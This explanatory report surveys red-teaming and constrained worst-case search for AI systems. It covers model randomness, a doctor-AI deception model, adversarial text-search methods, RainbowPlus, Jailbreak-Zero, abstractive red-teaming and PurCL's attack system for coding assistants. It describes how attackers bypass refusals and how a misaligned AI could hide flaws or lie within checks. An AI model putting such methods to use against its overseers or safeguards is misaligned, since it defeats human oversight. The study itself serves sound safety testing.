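Alice has to be unpredictable, and current language models are bad at this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with versions further trained to follow instructions and please human raters. The paper calls the trained versions "aligned", a label that here doesn't refer to hidden aims. When asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10, Meta's own aligned version answered 7 most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform.

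West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. These are win rates minus loss rates, in percentage points, for the larger models:

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
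| Best aligned version | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta's aligned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. In equilibrium, the matching player picks each of two options half the time, however large the prize for matching on one of them. When Foster made that prize eight times the base amount, the models picked the option with the larger prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Human players in an earlier experiment did much the same.

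When the two prizes were equal, the models nearly always picked whichever option the prompt listed first. Each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster had reversed the order in half of the prompts, so each option's overall share was near 50%, even though almost every choice was predictable from the order. A tester who looked only at overall shares would have concluded that the models were choosing at random. An AI that used some detail of the request to choose where to put a flaw could pass the same check.

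Foster also told the models which probabilities to use, and none followed them reliably without help. A tool that supplied random numbers made them follow the probabilities much more accurately, but most were still exploitable in the game.

These experiments show what models do when somebody simply asks them to play. Training against an opponent that punishes every pattern might teach them to do better, but nobody has tested that on the game Pfau and Irving propose. An outside source of randomness is only a partial substitute. If an AI writes ten programs and a die picks one, the die helps only if some of the ten lack the flaw.

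### Limiting what the AI can influence

Overseers who can neither detect a harmful choice nor randomize the choice can still reduce how much depends on it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this for a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or do harm. The doctor can check the AI's claims against past data, so a misaligned AI's lies have to fit that data.

Suppose 40 out of 100 patients need a risky treatment. The doctor gains one point for treating a patient who needs it, loses one for treating a patient who doesn't, and gets nothing for leaving a patient untreated. Treating everyone would score 40 − 60 = −20, so without help the doctor treats nobody and scores 0.

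The doctor now gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how it relates to need. In the best case, the group of 40 contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the doctor scores 40. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that 40 of the 60 patients in the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This report matches the known total, so the doctor treats all 60, none of whom needs treatment, and scores −60.

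The doctor can limit the loss by revealing less. If only 25 in 100 patients need treatment and the attribute separates one patient from the other 99, the AI can cause at most one unnecessary treatment. To get the other 99 treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which contradicts the known total of 25. But an honest AI can then help with only one patient.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that for groups in which fewer than a third need treatment, each additional point of possible gain comes with one additional point of possible loss. A doctor who gives the best case more than half the weight should therefore reveal everything useful about such a group, and one who gives it less than half should reveal nothing. When the share who need treatment is closer to 50%, the AI can lie more, and each additional point of possible gain comes with more than one point of possible loss.

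The model assumes an AI that knows everything and wants the exact opposite of what the doctor wants, so its worst case is severe. It is optimistic in another way, because each mistake harms only one patient and the total harm is the sum of these losses. In software, even if a company lets an untrusted AI write only 1% of its code, a single function in that 1% might give an attacker access to everything else.

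## How do you search text and other discrete inputs under a performance limit?

A tester looking for the most harmful text that still meets a standard can try only a tiny share of the possible texts, so the result depends heavily on how the search chooses which to try next. Researchers have compared many search methods on a harmless task, in which a classifier labels a review positive or negative and a program swaps words for near-synonyms until the label is wrong. The harm measure is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. The performance measure is how closely the altered review matches the original in meaning, because if the swaps make a positive review negative, the classifier is right to call it negative.

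In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. With five substitutes per word, a 20-word review has about 3.7 × 10^15 altered versions.

### Why following a gradient doesn't work for words

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the harm fastest. With an image, a program can follow the gradient by making some pixels slightly brighter, recalculating and repeating. A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, so it has a gradient too. But almost none of the points between two words correspond to a word, so the program has to jump all the way to another word, and the gradient only describes what happens near the starting point.

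Suppose each word is represented by a single number, with the original word at 0 and a substitute at 3. If the gradient of the harm at 0 is 2, a linear estimate of the swap's effect is an increase of 2 × 3 = 6. But if the harm peaks at 0.5 and then falls, the swap may reduce it.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways to attack a text classifier on Yelp reviews, changing at most 20% of the words. Choosing swaps from the gradient alone succeeded 9.1% of the time. Testing swaps one at a time and keeping the best succeeded 45.0% of the time. A combined method, which used the gradient only to pick five promising words and then tested combinations of substitutes for them, succeeded 55.9% of the time and took about a quarter as long as testing one swap at a time. The comparison somewhat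 favours the combined method, because randomness in the classifier's output could hide the effect of a single swap.

### Five kinds of search

Greedy search tests every permitted swap, keeps the one that gives the highest harm, and repeats from the new text. In the 20-word review, three swaps take 100 + 95 + 90 = 285 queries (runs of the classifier). A version that uses fewer queries first ranks the words by how much the score changes when each is deleted, then tests substitutes for one word at a time in that order. Three swaps then take 20 queries for the ranking and 15 for the substitutes, or 35 in total. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) points out that the ranking takes one query per word before the first swap, which is a disadvantage on long texts.

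Beam search works like greedy search but keeps several texts at each step. If it keeps eight texts, three swaps take up to 100 + 760 + 720 = 1,580 queries. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses a version that continues until it finds several successful texts, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of altered texts. In each round, the program picks pairs of texts, favouring those with high harm, combines their swaps and adds a new swap. With 60 texts, 20 rounds and five substitutes to test for each new swap, this takes up to 6,000 queries. Some versions also keep an archive of the best text in each category, so that one successful kind of change doesn't crowd out the others. Reviews, for example, could be categorised by the number of words changed.

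A trained generator is a language model that writes the altered reviews. The program scores them and trains the generator to write more reviews like the highest-scoring ones. Training can take many thousands of queries, but the generator can then apply what it has learned to new reviews, while the other methods start over with each one.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far. The model predicts the harm of untested texts and how uncertain each prediction is, and the program tests the texts with the highest expected improvement over the best one found. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, used a version that learns which word positions matter most. Once it has fooled the classifier, it looks for a text with fewer changes. On Yelp reviews, their method needed 486 queries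 on average, compared with 1,036 for a greedy method using the same synonyms. With a different set of synonyms, it needed 283, compared with 86,611 for a method called particle swarm. The drawback is that the time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of results, so doubling the results makes fitting take eight times as long. Lee and colleagues limit this by working on one block of text at a time and using only some of the earlier results.

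Yoo and colleagues compared several of the other methods using the same substitutes and the same pass-or-fail checks on grammar and meaning. These are some of their results against BERT, an early language model from Google, with the average number of queries per success:

| Method | Short film reviews | Longer Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word ranking | 54.0%, 40 queries | 54.3%, 238 queries |
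| Greedy | 59.4%, 69 queries | 63.2%, 1,480 queries |
| Beam search, eight texts | 65.8%, 303 queries | 67.3%, 9,674 queries |
| Evolutionary | 65.6%, 1,063 queries | 62.1%, 8,257 queries |
| Particle swarm | 65.4%, 2,078 queries | 74.9%, 28,971 queries |

Particle swarm resembles evolutionary search but also moves each text towards the best ones found so far. On short reviews, the last three methods succeed about equally often, and beam search uses the fewest queries of the three. On long reviews, word ranking achieves most of beam search's success rate with about 2% of the queries.

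When comparing search methods, it's important to use the same substitutes and checks for each, because a looser limit can make a search look better than it is. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports that its evolutionary search cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while a rival method cut it only to 27.6%. But the evolutionary search changed 21% of the words and used 92 queries, compared with 13% and 59 for the rival. It also didn't require a substitute to be the same part of speech or the new text to meet a similarity threshold, so part of its lead may come from the looser limit.

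Similarity scores can also miss changes in meaning. The methods that Singh and colleagues tested sometimes replaced one city with another, because city names appear in similar contexts.

### A case where greedy search fails

Suppose a tester can make two swaps and has three to choose from:

| Swaps | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 |

Greedy search starts with swap 3, because it does the most harm by itself. It then adds either of the other swaps, for a total harm of 4. The best pair, swaps 1 and 2, does twice as much harm, but greedy search never tests it. Ranking the words first gives the same result.

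Swaps like 1 and 2 could occur in a computer program. One might remove a check on the length of a piece of text, and the other might let outsiders supply that text. Either may be nearly harmless on its own.

A beam search that keeps two texts finds the best pair. After the first step it keeps the text with swap 3 and a text with one of the other swaps, and extending the second text leads to the pair, which has a harm of 8. But if there were another swap with a harm of 3, the text with that swap would take the second place in the beam, and the search would miss the pair again.

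Evolutionary search can find the pair by chance. Suppose the population has equal numbers of texts with each single swap. The program picks two parents, each with a probability proportional to its harm, and a child inherits each of their swaps half the time. The chance that a child has both swap 1 and swap 2 is 2 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 2%. The chance that at least one of 60 children has both is about 70%.

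Testing every pair of swaps is the only way to be certain of finding the best pair. In the 20-word review, this takes 4,750 queries, and testing every set of three swaps takes 142,500.

### When greedy search is safe

Greedy search has a guarantee if the harm meets two conditions: it never falls as the tester adds swaps, and each swap adds no more harm than it would have added earlier. Mathematicians call the second condition submodularity. If both hold, greedy search with k swaps reaches at least this share of the greatest possible harm:

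1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

The share is 75% for two swaps. It falls as k grows, but always stays above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

To see why, let H be the harm of the best k swaps, and suppose the unchanged text has zero harm. At any point in the search, adding all k of these swaps would bring the harm to at least H. Since each swap adds less when others are already present, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to H alone. Greedy search picks a swap that does at least as well, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of H.

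In the example, greedy search reached only 50%, so one of the conditions must have failed. The second failed because swap 2 adds 1 by itself but 7 after swap 1.

Lei and colleagues avoid the first problem by choosing which words the tester may change. Allowing one more word to change can't lower the highest harm, because the tester can leave that word alone. The second condition is much harder to meet, and they prove it only for two simplified kinds of neural network, under narrow assumptions. One kind processes groups of words that don't overlap, and the proof considers only swaps that push the output in the desired direction. The other passes a single number from word to word. Modern language models are far more complicated. In general, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that always solves it.

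A tester can check the second condition on a sample of pairs of swaps. The condition fails if any pair does more harm than its two swaps do separately, but finding no such pair in the sample doesn't prove that none exists.

### When the limit is on performance

The 63% guarantee applies when the number of swaps is limited. A performance standard instead limits the total performance lost, and some swaps reduce performance more than others.

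Suppose the standard allows performance to fall by 5 points. One swap adds 5 to the harm and lowers performance by 5 points, while each of five others adds 4 to the harm and lowers performance by 1 point. If the harms add up, ordinary greedy search takes the first swap, which uses the whole allowance, and ends with a total harm of 5, although the other five swaps together would have reached 20.

Choosing the swap with the most harm per point finds the 20, but this rule can also fail. Suppose one swap adds 2 harm for 1 point and another adds 5 harm for 5 points. The rule selects the first swap, and the second then no longer fits within the limit, so the search ends with a harm of 2 instead of 5.

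The tester can still get a weaker guarantee by running the harm-per-point search, separately finding the most harmful single swap that meets the standard, and keeping the better result. The guarantee holds if each swap uses a fixed number of points, whatever the other swaps are, and the harm meets the same two conditions as before. The earlier argument then applies, with the share of points that each swap uses in place of 1/k. It shows that when the next swap no longer fits, the swaps chosen so far and that extra swap together reach at least 63% of the greatest harm possible within the standard. Their combined harm can't exceed the harm of the chosen swaps plus the harm of the extra swap alone, so one of the two must reach at least half of 63%, or about 32%.

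Even this guarantee fails if the changes' effects on performance interact. For example, renaming a function only where it is defined, or only where it is called, breaks a program, but making both changes together keeps the program up to standard. If the pair also does great harm, a search that never accepts a failing program could miss all of that harm, so it can't guarantee finding any fixed percentage of the worst case.

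### Three ways to enforce the limit

The simplest method is to discard every candidate that fails the standard. Everything the search returns then meets the standard, apart from measurement errors, but the search can't use a broken program as a step towards a working one. Discarding also wastes most of the search's effort when few candidates pass, such as one in a thousand, and a pass or fail result doesn't show which of the rejected candidates came close.

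A second method subtracts a penalty from a candidate's harm score for each point by which it misses the standard. Among the buyer's five candidates from the start of the report, with the standard at 90, D has a harm of 9 but misses by 30 points, so a penalty of 0.05 per point leaves it with 7.5. B passes with a harm of 6, so the search still returns D, which the buyer would reject. The penalty has to exceed 0.1 per point for B to win, but the tester can work that out only after finding both candidates. A very large penalty makes the search avoid failing candidates, which brings back the problems of discarding them.

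Some searches instead add harm to a multiple of performance, without using the standard at all. This can miss the answer whatever the multiple is. Suppose three texts have these scores:

| Text | Performance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 |
| Y | 90 | 2 |
| Z | 60 | 10 |

With a standard of 90, Y is the constrained worst case. But Y doesn't win at any multiple, because it beats X only when the multiple is below 0.2 and beats Z only when it is above about 0.27.

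The third method keeps an archive of the best trade-offs between performance and harm, which are the candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Of the buyer's five candidates, the archive drops C, because B performs better and is more harmful. It keeps A, B, D and E, and the tester can find the worst case at any performance standard among these four.

The archive wastes queries on candidates like E, which no buyer would accept. It can also become very large. If harm and performance were unrelated, an archive given 10,000 random candidates would keep only about 10, or about 49 with a third unrelated measure. But if harm always rose as performance fell, it would keep all 10,000. When scores are noisy, a candidate with a lucky score can also push out better ones and stay in the archive until it is retested.

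A tester can combine the methods by using a penalty or an archive to let the search pass through failing candidates, then applying the real performance limit only to the final results.

### RainbowPlus

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) uses evolutionary search to find prompts that get unsafe replies from chat models. It stores the prompts in an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination of risk category and attack style. The archive doesn't record trade-offs between harm and performance.

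In each round, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a cell, and a small language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The program drops rewrites that are too similar to the original and sends the rest to the model under test. A judge model then estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe. The program archives every prompt whose reply scores above 0.6, whereas an earlier method, Rainbow, kept only one prompt per cell.

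Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 rounds from six sets of starting prompts. Against the model Llama 3.1 8B, RainbowPlus had success rates of about 70% to 76%, compared with 36% to 47% for Rainbow. The gap was much wider against Gemma 2 9B, where the rates from one starting set were 82.6% for RainbowPlus and 2.8% for Rainbow. RainbowPlus also found far more distinct prompts. Against Ministral 8B, it found 10,418 and Rainbow found 100.

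The 0.6 threshold probably explains part of the gap in success rates, since an archive that admits only high-scoring prompts should do better in a later test. The judge in that test was a larger model from the same family as the judge in the search, so the two may make the same mistakes. The score also doesn't measure whether the prompt looks like something a user would write or whether the unsafe reply would be useful. RainbowPlus finds many kinds of failure, but it doesn't search for the worst one under a performance limit.

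### Jailbreak-Zero

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured how much less often a search succeeds when its prompts have to resemble those of real users. In their main experiments, a language model read descriptions of 14 safety policies and wrote 20,000 prompts for each, meant to produce replies that violate the policy. The model under test, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1.4 million replies. A prompt counted as successful only if a judge called all five of its replies unsafe.

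Requiring five unsafe replies out of five selects prompts that work reliably. A prompt that gets an unsafe reply 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing, while one that gets an unsafe reply half the time has only a 3% chance.

Hu and colleagues used a score called fidelity to measure how closely generated prompts resembled real user prompts. They trained a small language model on real prompts, then divided its perplexity on the real prompts by its perplexity on the generated ones. A score of 0.5 means the generated prompts had about twice the perplexity of real ones.

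They tried two ways to raise fidelity. The first blended the generator's next-token probabilities with those of a model trained on real prompts, giving that model a weight of 10% or 20%. The second trained the generator on pairs of prompts, some contrasting a successful prompt with an unsuccessful one and others contrasting two successful prompts, one with high fidelity and one with low.

| Generator | Success rate | Fidelity |
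|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.1% | 0.475 |
| No extra training, 10% weight on real prompts | 18.9% | 0.483 |
| No extra training, 20% weight on real prompts | 12.6% | 0.498 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 0.433 |
| Trained for success, plus 500 fidelity pairs per policy | 53.5% | 0.520 |
| Trained for success, plus 1,000 fidelity pairs per policy | 50.9% | 0.553 |

In both halves of the table, higher fidelity comes with lower success. But the last two generators beat all three untrained ones on both measures, so the first three rows mostly show the limits of a weak search. A tester who had tried only blending might have concluded that realistic prompts rarely cause failures.

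The paper describes its method as a path to Pareto optimality, where no measure can improve without another getting worse. The experiments show large improvements over the starting point, but they don't rule out a better trade-off. Fidelity is an average, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any particular successful prompt looks natural. Finding the constrained worst case would require checking each prompt separately.

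Training the target to refuse the prompts that the search had found helped only a little. One version of the generator, trained for success, variety and fidelity, initially had a success rate of 48.4%. Its success rate fell to 39.4% after two rounds in which Hu and colleagues trained the target to refuse and then retrained the generator.

### Abstractive red-teaming

A prompt that a search has carefully tuned may never occur in real use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore search for categories of ordinary queries. A category is a short description of features, such as the topic, the language and the format of the answer. The researchers score each one in four steps:

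1. A language model trained on descriptions of 1.4 million public user queries proposes a category.
2. A second model writes 16 queries that fit it.
3. The model under test answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour.
4. The average rating becomes the category's score.

They tried two searches. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The model that writes the queries stays fixed, which helps keep the queries natural. The second search stores the five queries with the worst answers so far and asks a language model what they have in common. It then tests categories made from some of those features, along with random categories.

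Each search had a budget of 102,400 queries, enough to score 6,400 categories at 16 queries each. Rahn and colleagues compared the searches with picking categories at random. These are the average scores of the best category found for GPT-4.1 Mini, where higher means worse behaviour and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Principle concerns | Random | Reinforcement learning | Stored queries |
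|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both searches beat random sampling in every setting tested. The search with stored queries improved faster on a small budget, while reinforcement learning usually ended slightly higher.

These scores don't account for whether a query openly asks for bad behaviour, and many of the worst categories resembled deliberate attempts to get it. Rahn and colleagues therefore added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too directly. This is a form of discarding, with a threshold the tester can adjust. The filtered searches still found failures on innocent-looking queries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when users asked for humorous course names, and Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes when users asked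 for business ideas in a legal but unofficial market.

Some failures depended on a combination of features. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues describe how queries about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A greedy search that added one feature at a time could miss such a combination, just as it missed swaps 1 and 2.

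Because the scores are noisy, a tester should measure the best-scoring category again. The score doesn't measure how often users will send such queries, but even a category that makes up one query in a million would come up about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million queries daily.

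## How does this compare with red-teaming and ordinary adversarial testing?

The developers of RainbowPlus and abstractive red-teaming call their methods red-teaming, although programs do most of the searching. The names of testing methods overlap a good deal, so this table describes each one in its usual form:

| | Worst-case design | Red-teaming | Adversarial testing | Constrained worst-case search |
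|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | A set of designs, a set of conditions and a score | Often only a broad aim and a time limit | The allowed changes to an input and a test for failure | A search space, a performance standard and a harm measure |
| Who searches | A program | People, programs or both | Usually a program | Usually a program |
| What counts as a finding | The design whose worst score is best | Any behaviour the testers consider harmful | Any allowed input that causes a failure | The most harmful candidate that meets the standard |
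| What an empty result means | No design in the set is good enough in every condition, if the search was complete | These people found nothing with their time and tools | This program found no failure among the inputs it tried | The search found no serious harm among the good candidates it tried |
| Main cost | Testing many designs in many conditions | Skilled people's time | Runs of the system | Runs of the system, plus measuring performance as well as harm |

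The buyer's five candidates show how adversarial testing differs from constrained search. Suppose any harm above 5 counts as a failure. Adversarial testing may stop at E, the most harmful candidate, even though the buyer would never accept it. Constrained search returns B, the most harmful candidate the buyer would accept. It can't stop at the first failure it finds, because a worse one may remain.

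### Choosing the design with the best worst case

Worst-case design helps somebody decide what to build. Let f(x, θ) be the score of design x in condition θ. The designer wants the x that gives:

max over x of [ min over θ of f(x, θ) ]

The inner part finds the worst condition for one design, and the outer part picks the design that does best in its own worst condition. If f measures harm instead, the order becomes min-max, which is the problem's usual name.

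Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, apply this to a self-driving car stuck behind a slower car whose driver may steer either way. A simplified version, with invented scores, has three plans:

| Plan | Other car moves left | Other car moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Overtake on the right | 1 | 0 |
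| Stay behind | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Overtaking on either side could score 0, so the best single plan is to stay behind, which guarantees 0.3. But choosing the side by coin toss scores 0.5 on average, whichever way the other car moves. This works only if the other driver can't learn the result of the toss in advance.

The best mixture always guarantees at least as much as the best single plan, because a single plan is a mixture that gives one plan all the probability. The advantage can be arbitrarily large. Without the option of staying behind, the best single plan would guarantee 0, while the coin toss would still guarantee 0.5.

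However, the mixture guarantees only an average. If the other driver always moves left, the car still scores 0 on half of its drives. This may be acceptable if a 0 means a short delay, but the designer should give a crash a much lower score. With −10 in place of 0, the coin toss averages −4.5, and staying behind is best again.

Sessa and colleagues assume that nobody knows the scores beforehand and that every test is noisy. Their program fits a statistical model to the results so far and repeats three steps:

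1. A simulated opponent gives more weight to conditions in which the designs chosen so far seem to score badly.
2. The program picks the design with the highest optimistic estimate under those weights.
3. It tests that design in the condition where the model is least certain of the score.

The program then returns an equal mixture of all its picks. Sessa and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, the mixture's worst average score is very likely to be within ε of the best possible. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of tests in their proof. The proof also assumes that the list of conditions is finite and that the score is smooth, so similar designs score similarly. The smoothness assumption suits steering angles much better than text.

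In 1,000 simulated ten-second drives, the best single plan never overtook the other car. The mixture overtook it 408 times and braked behind it in the rest. The scores came from a formula and the other driver was a program, so these results illustrate how cautious a single plan can be but provide little evidence about safety on real roads.

### How varied red-teaming is

Red-teaming gives testers much more freedom. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, mostly by private companies, and 104 research papers. Some exercises looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security, but looking for "harmful" behaviour in general was more common.

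The testers were selected experts, members of the public or other language models. Members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Most people used the models through an ordinary interface, but some experts got versions without safeguards.

Red-teamers with little time kept returning to topics where harmful replies were easy to get, so the harder topics may have gone untested. When a red-teaming exercise reports no failures on a topic, it could be because nobody tried to find any.

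Readers often can't check this, because companies report so little. Only three of the six exercises surveyed led to published examples of harmful behaviour, including one whose 38,961 attacks were all published. The full cost was not disclosed for any of the six. Reporting remained incomplete after that survey. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that Amazon described its red-teaming methods but not the results.

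Still, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour in all six cases that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A fixed harm measure can't detect a kind of harm its designer never thought of, but a person can notice something odd and follow it up.

### Tools and instructions

The choice of software also limits what a red team can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to hiring people to test a bank's security. Lockpicks help a team test the doors, but a team trying to talk its way past the staff would do better with personnel files, and carrying lockpicks might even give it away.

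A CSET researcher examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Some tools run a fixed set of prompts, which is convenient, but they can't adapt to a reply or test a long conversation. Others let testers build almost any test, but require programming skills and the testers' own data. A tool that hides malicious instructions in emails might show that an office assistant leaks company data, but it would not show whether the assistant might destroy files on its own during ordinary work.

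More than half of the tools that run tests used AI models to judge the replies, and none had built-in support for human scoring. CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. If such a tool reports no failures, the judge could have missed them.

The instructions matter too, even when the tools stay the same. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried every attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 trials.

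Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm explicitly did worse. The pattern held when a frontier model took both roles.

The original instructions were for people, who may respond to them differently from an AI attacker. A higher success rate also doesn't mean the attacks found more serious harm or more kinds of harm. But a developer who reports a low success rate without publishing the instructions leaves out something that may have lowered the rate.

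### PurCL's search for realistic requests

In *ASTRA* (2025), Xu, Shen and colleagues from Purdue University's PurCL team describe a system that automatically searches only realistic requests to a coding assistant, meaning those a software developer might plausibly make. The search excludes unrealistic requests, such as asking the assistant to write a novel.

PurCL's developers argue that newer models are getting better at rejecting strange requests, and that failures on realistic requests are more informative about ordinary use. They report that the latest defences easily stopped 17 earlier attacks, most of which relied on unrealistic settings. However, one of these attacks wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, and in their own tests no existing filter blocked more than 62% of attempts using it. Attackers could therefore still have a reason to use the unrealistic requests that PurCL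 leaves out.

Before the system tests its target, it builds a map of possible requests. The team chose the map's dimensions by hand, including the type of bug, the type of task and the programming features. Each dimension is a tree that runs from broad categories to specific cases. The system samples 3,000 combinations, turns them into requests and gives them to a panel of AI models and code-checking programs. It then samples more from branches where the panel finds more problems, but still picks some requests at random. The most useful requests are those for which the panel's safety judgments differ.

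The system then tries these borderline requests on the target. Each result changes the system's estimate for the whole branch, so one failure leads it to test similar requests. When the target refuses, the system asks for its reasons, looks for mistakes or missing steps in them, and rewrites the request to exploit them.

PurCL built this for a contest that Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. Five university teams built attacking programs and five built safe coding assistants from the same model. Each attacker had 200 conversations of up to five requests with each assistant. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack.

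The contest's organisers also imposed a performance condition by reducing the scores of assistants that became less useful. In the first tournament, one assistant resisted only 50.3% of attacks but kept its full usefulness, and its final score was 50.3. Another resisted 87.1% but lost about a quarter of its usefulness, and its final score was 27.1. The organisers also marked attackers down for repeating similar attacks.

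The harm measure was cruder, because an attack counted as a success whenever the attacker made a malicious request and the assistant replied with any code, even harmless code. This made the judges' work manageable, but it can overstate harm, just as counting every jailbroken answer can. The score also gave attackers no more credit for a serious failure than for a minor one, so they were not looking for the worst case.

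PurCL reports success rates above 70% for getting help with cyberattacks and above 50% for getting insecure code. Against one assistant, its success rate for cyberattack help rose from 22% in the second tournament to over 90% in the third, after PurCL replaced a simpler search method. The assistants also changed between tournaments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new method. In a separate simulation, the new search found failures faster than a simpler adaptive method with 100 to 300 conversations, but the two did about equally well with more.

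The cyberattack figures rely partly on PurCL's own AI judge. In the third tournament, the contest's human experts recorded successful cyberattack requests in at most 38 of 200 conversations in any pairing. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because attackers spent many of their conversations in the tournament seeking insecure code instead. Xu and colleagues say human judges struggled to recognise obscure threats, but also blame their own judge's errors for a drop of about 20% against one assistant in the insecure-code task.

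Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025) announced that PurCL won the attackers' prize. Eight experts picked the winners after an automated tournament, considering both the scores and the novelty of the attacks. The prize is therefore good evidence that experts valued the method, but it doesn't measure only how many failures the method finds.

### Training on the failures that testers find

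Finding failures helps most if developers can fix the whole class, and an early project showed how hard that is. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* in 2022. They wanted a language model to write story continuations in which nobody was injured. A second model, the classifier, checked each continuation and blocked those that seemed to describe an injury. The team could make the classifier very strict without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories.

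Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier would miss. Some had a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained the classifier on the failures and measured how long it took to find a new one:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

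Training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but it didn't stop them from finding failures. The tool offset much of this increase. With it, people needed 26 minutes after training, only slightly longer than they had needed without it before training. In a later review, Redwood said the project had fallen well short of its aim. Failures still turned up in random samples, and training had not eliminated even some of the most obvious ones.

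Newer evidence comes from Amazon's contest, where developers trained their assistants on attacks from earlier tournaments. Sahai and colleagues say the assistants became consistently safer against similar attacks. The attackers' average score fell from 30.0 in the first tournament to 25.1 in the third. The scores for second through fifth place fell, but the best attacker's score rose from 42.3 to 55.9, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

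In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Almost no attacks had succeeded against many of these defences in their original evaluations.

In the 2025 position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and colleagues argue that a decade of research on adversarial attacks produced many defences that looked effective until somebody tested them properly, and that work on language models risks repeating this. They want researchers to split the problem into smaller parts with results that others can measure, reproduce and compare.

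For example, a tester could put a secret password in a model's instructions and check whether an attacker can extract it. A simple program can compare the output with the password, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge's judgement of harm. The main objection to this kind of test is that a defence might protect passwords well and still fail to stop a fraudster from getting useful advice. Simple goals are therefore better for showing that a defence fails than for showing that a system is safe. If a defence can't protect even one known password, its developers have little reason to trust it against attackers with vaguer goals.

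### People, programs or both?

Studies comparing people with programs have mixed results. Rob Mulla and colleagues, in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), analysed 30 security challenges in which people tried to manipulate language models. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But people who worked by hand were often faster on problems that needed creativity. Those who chose to automate may also have already been more skilled.

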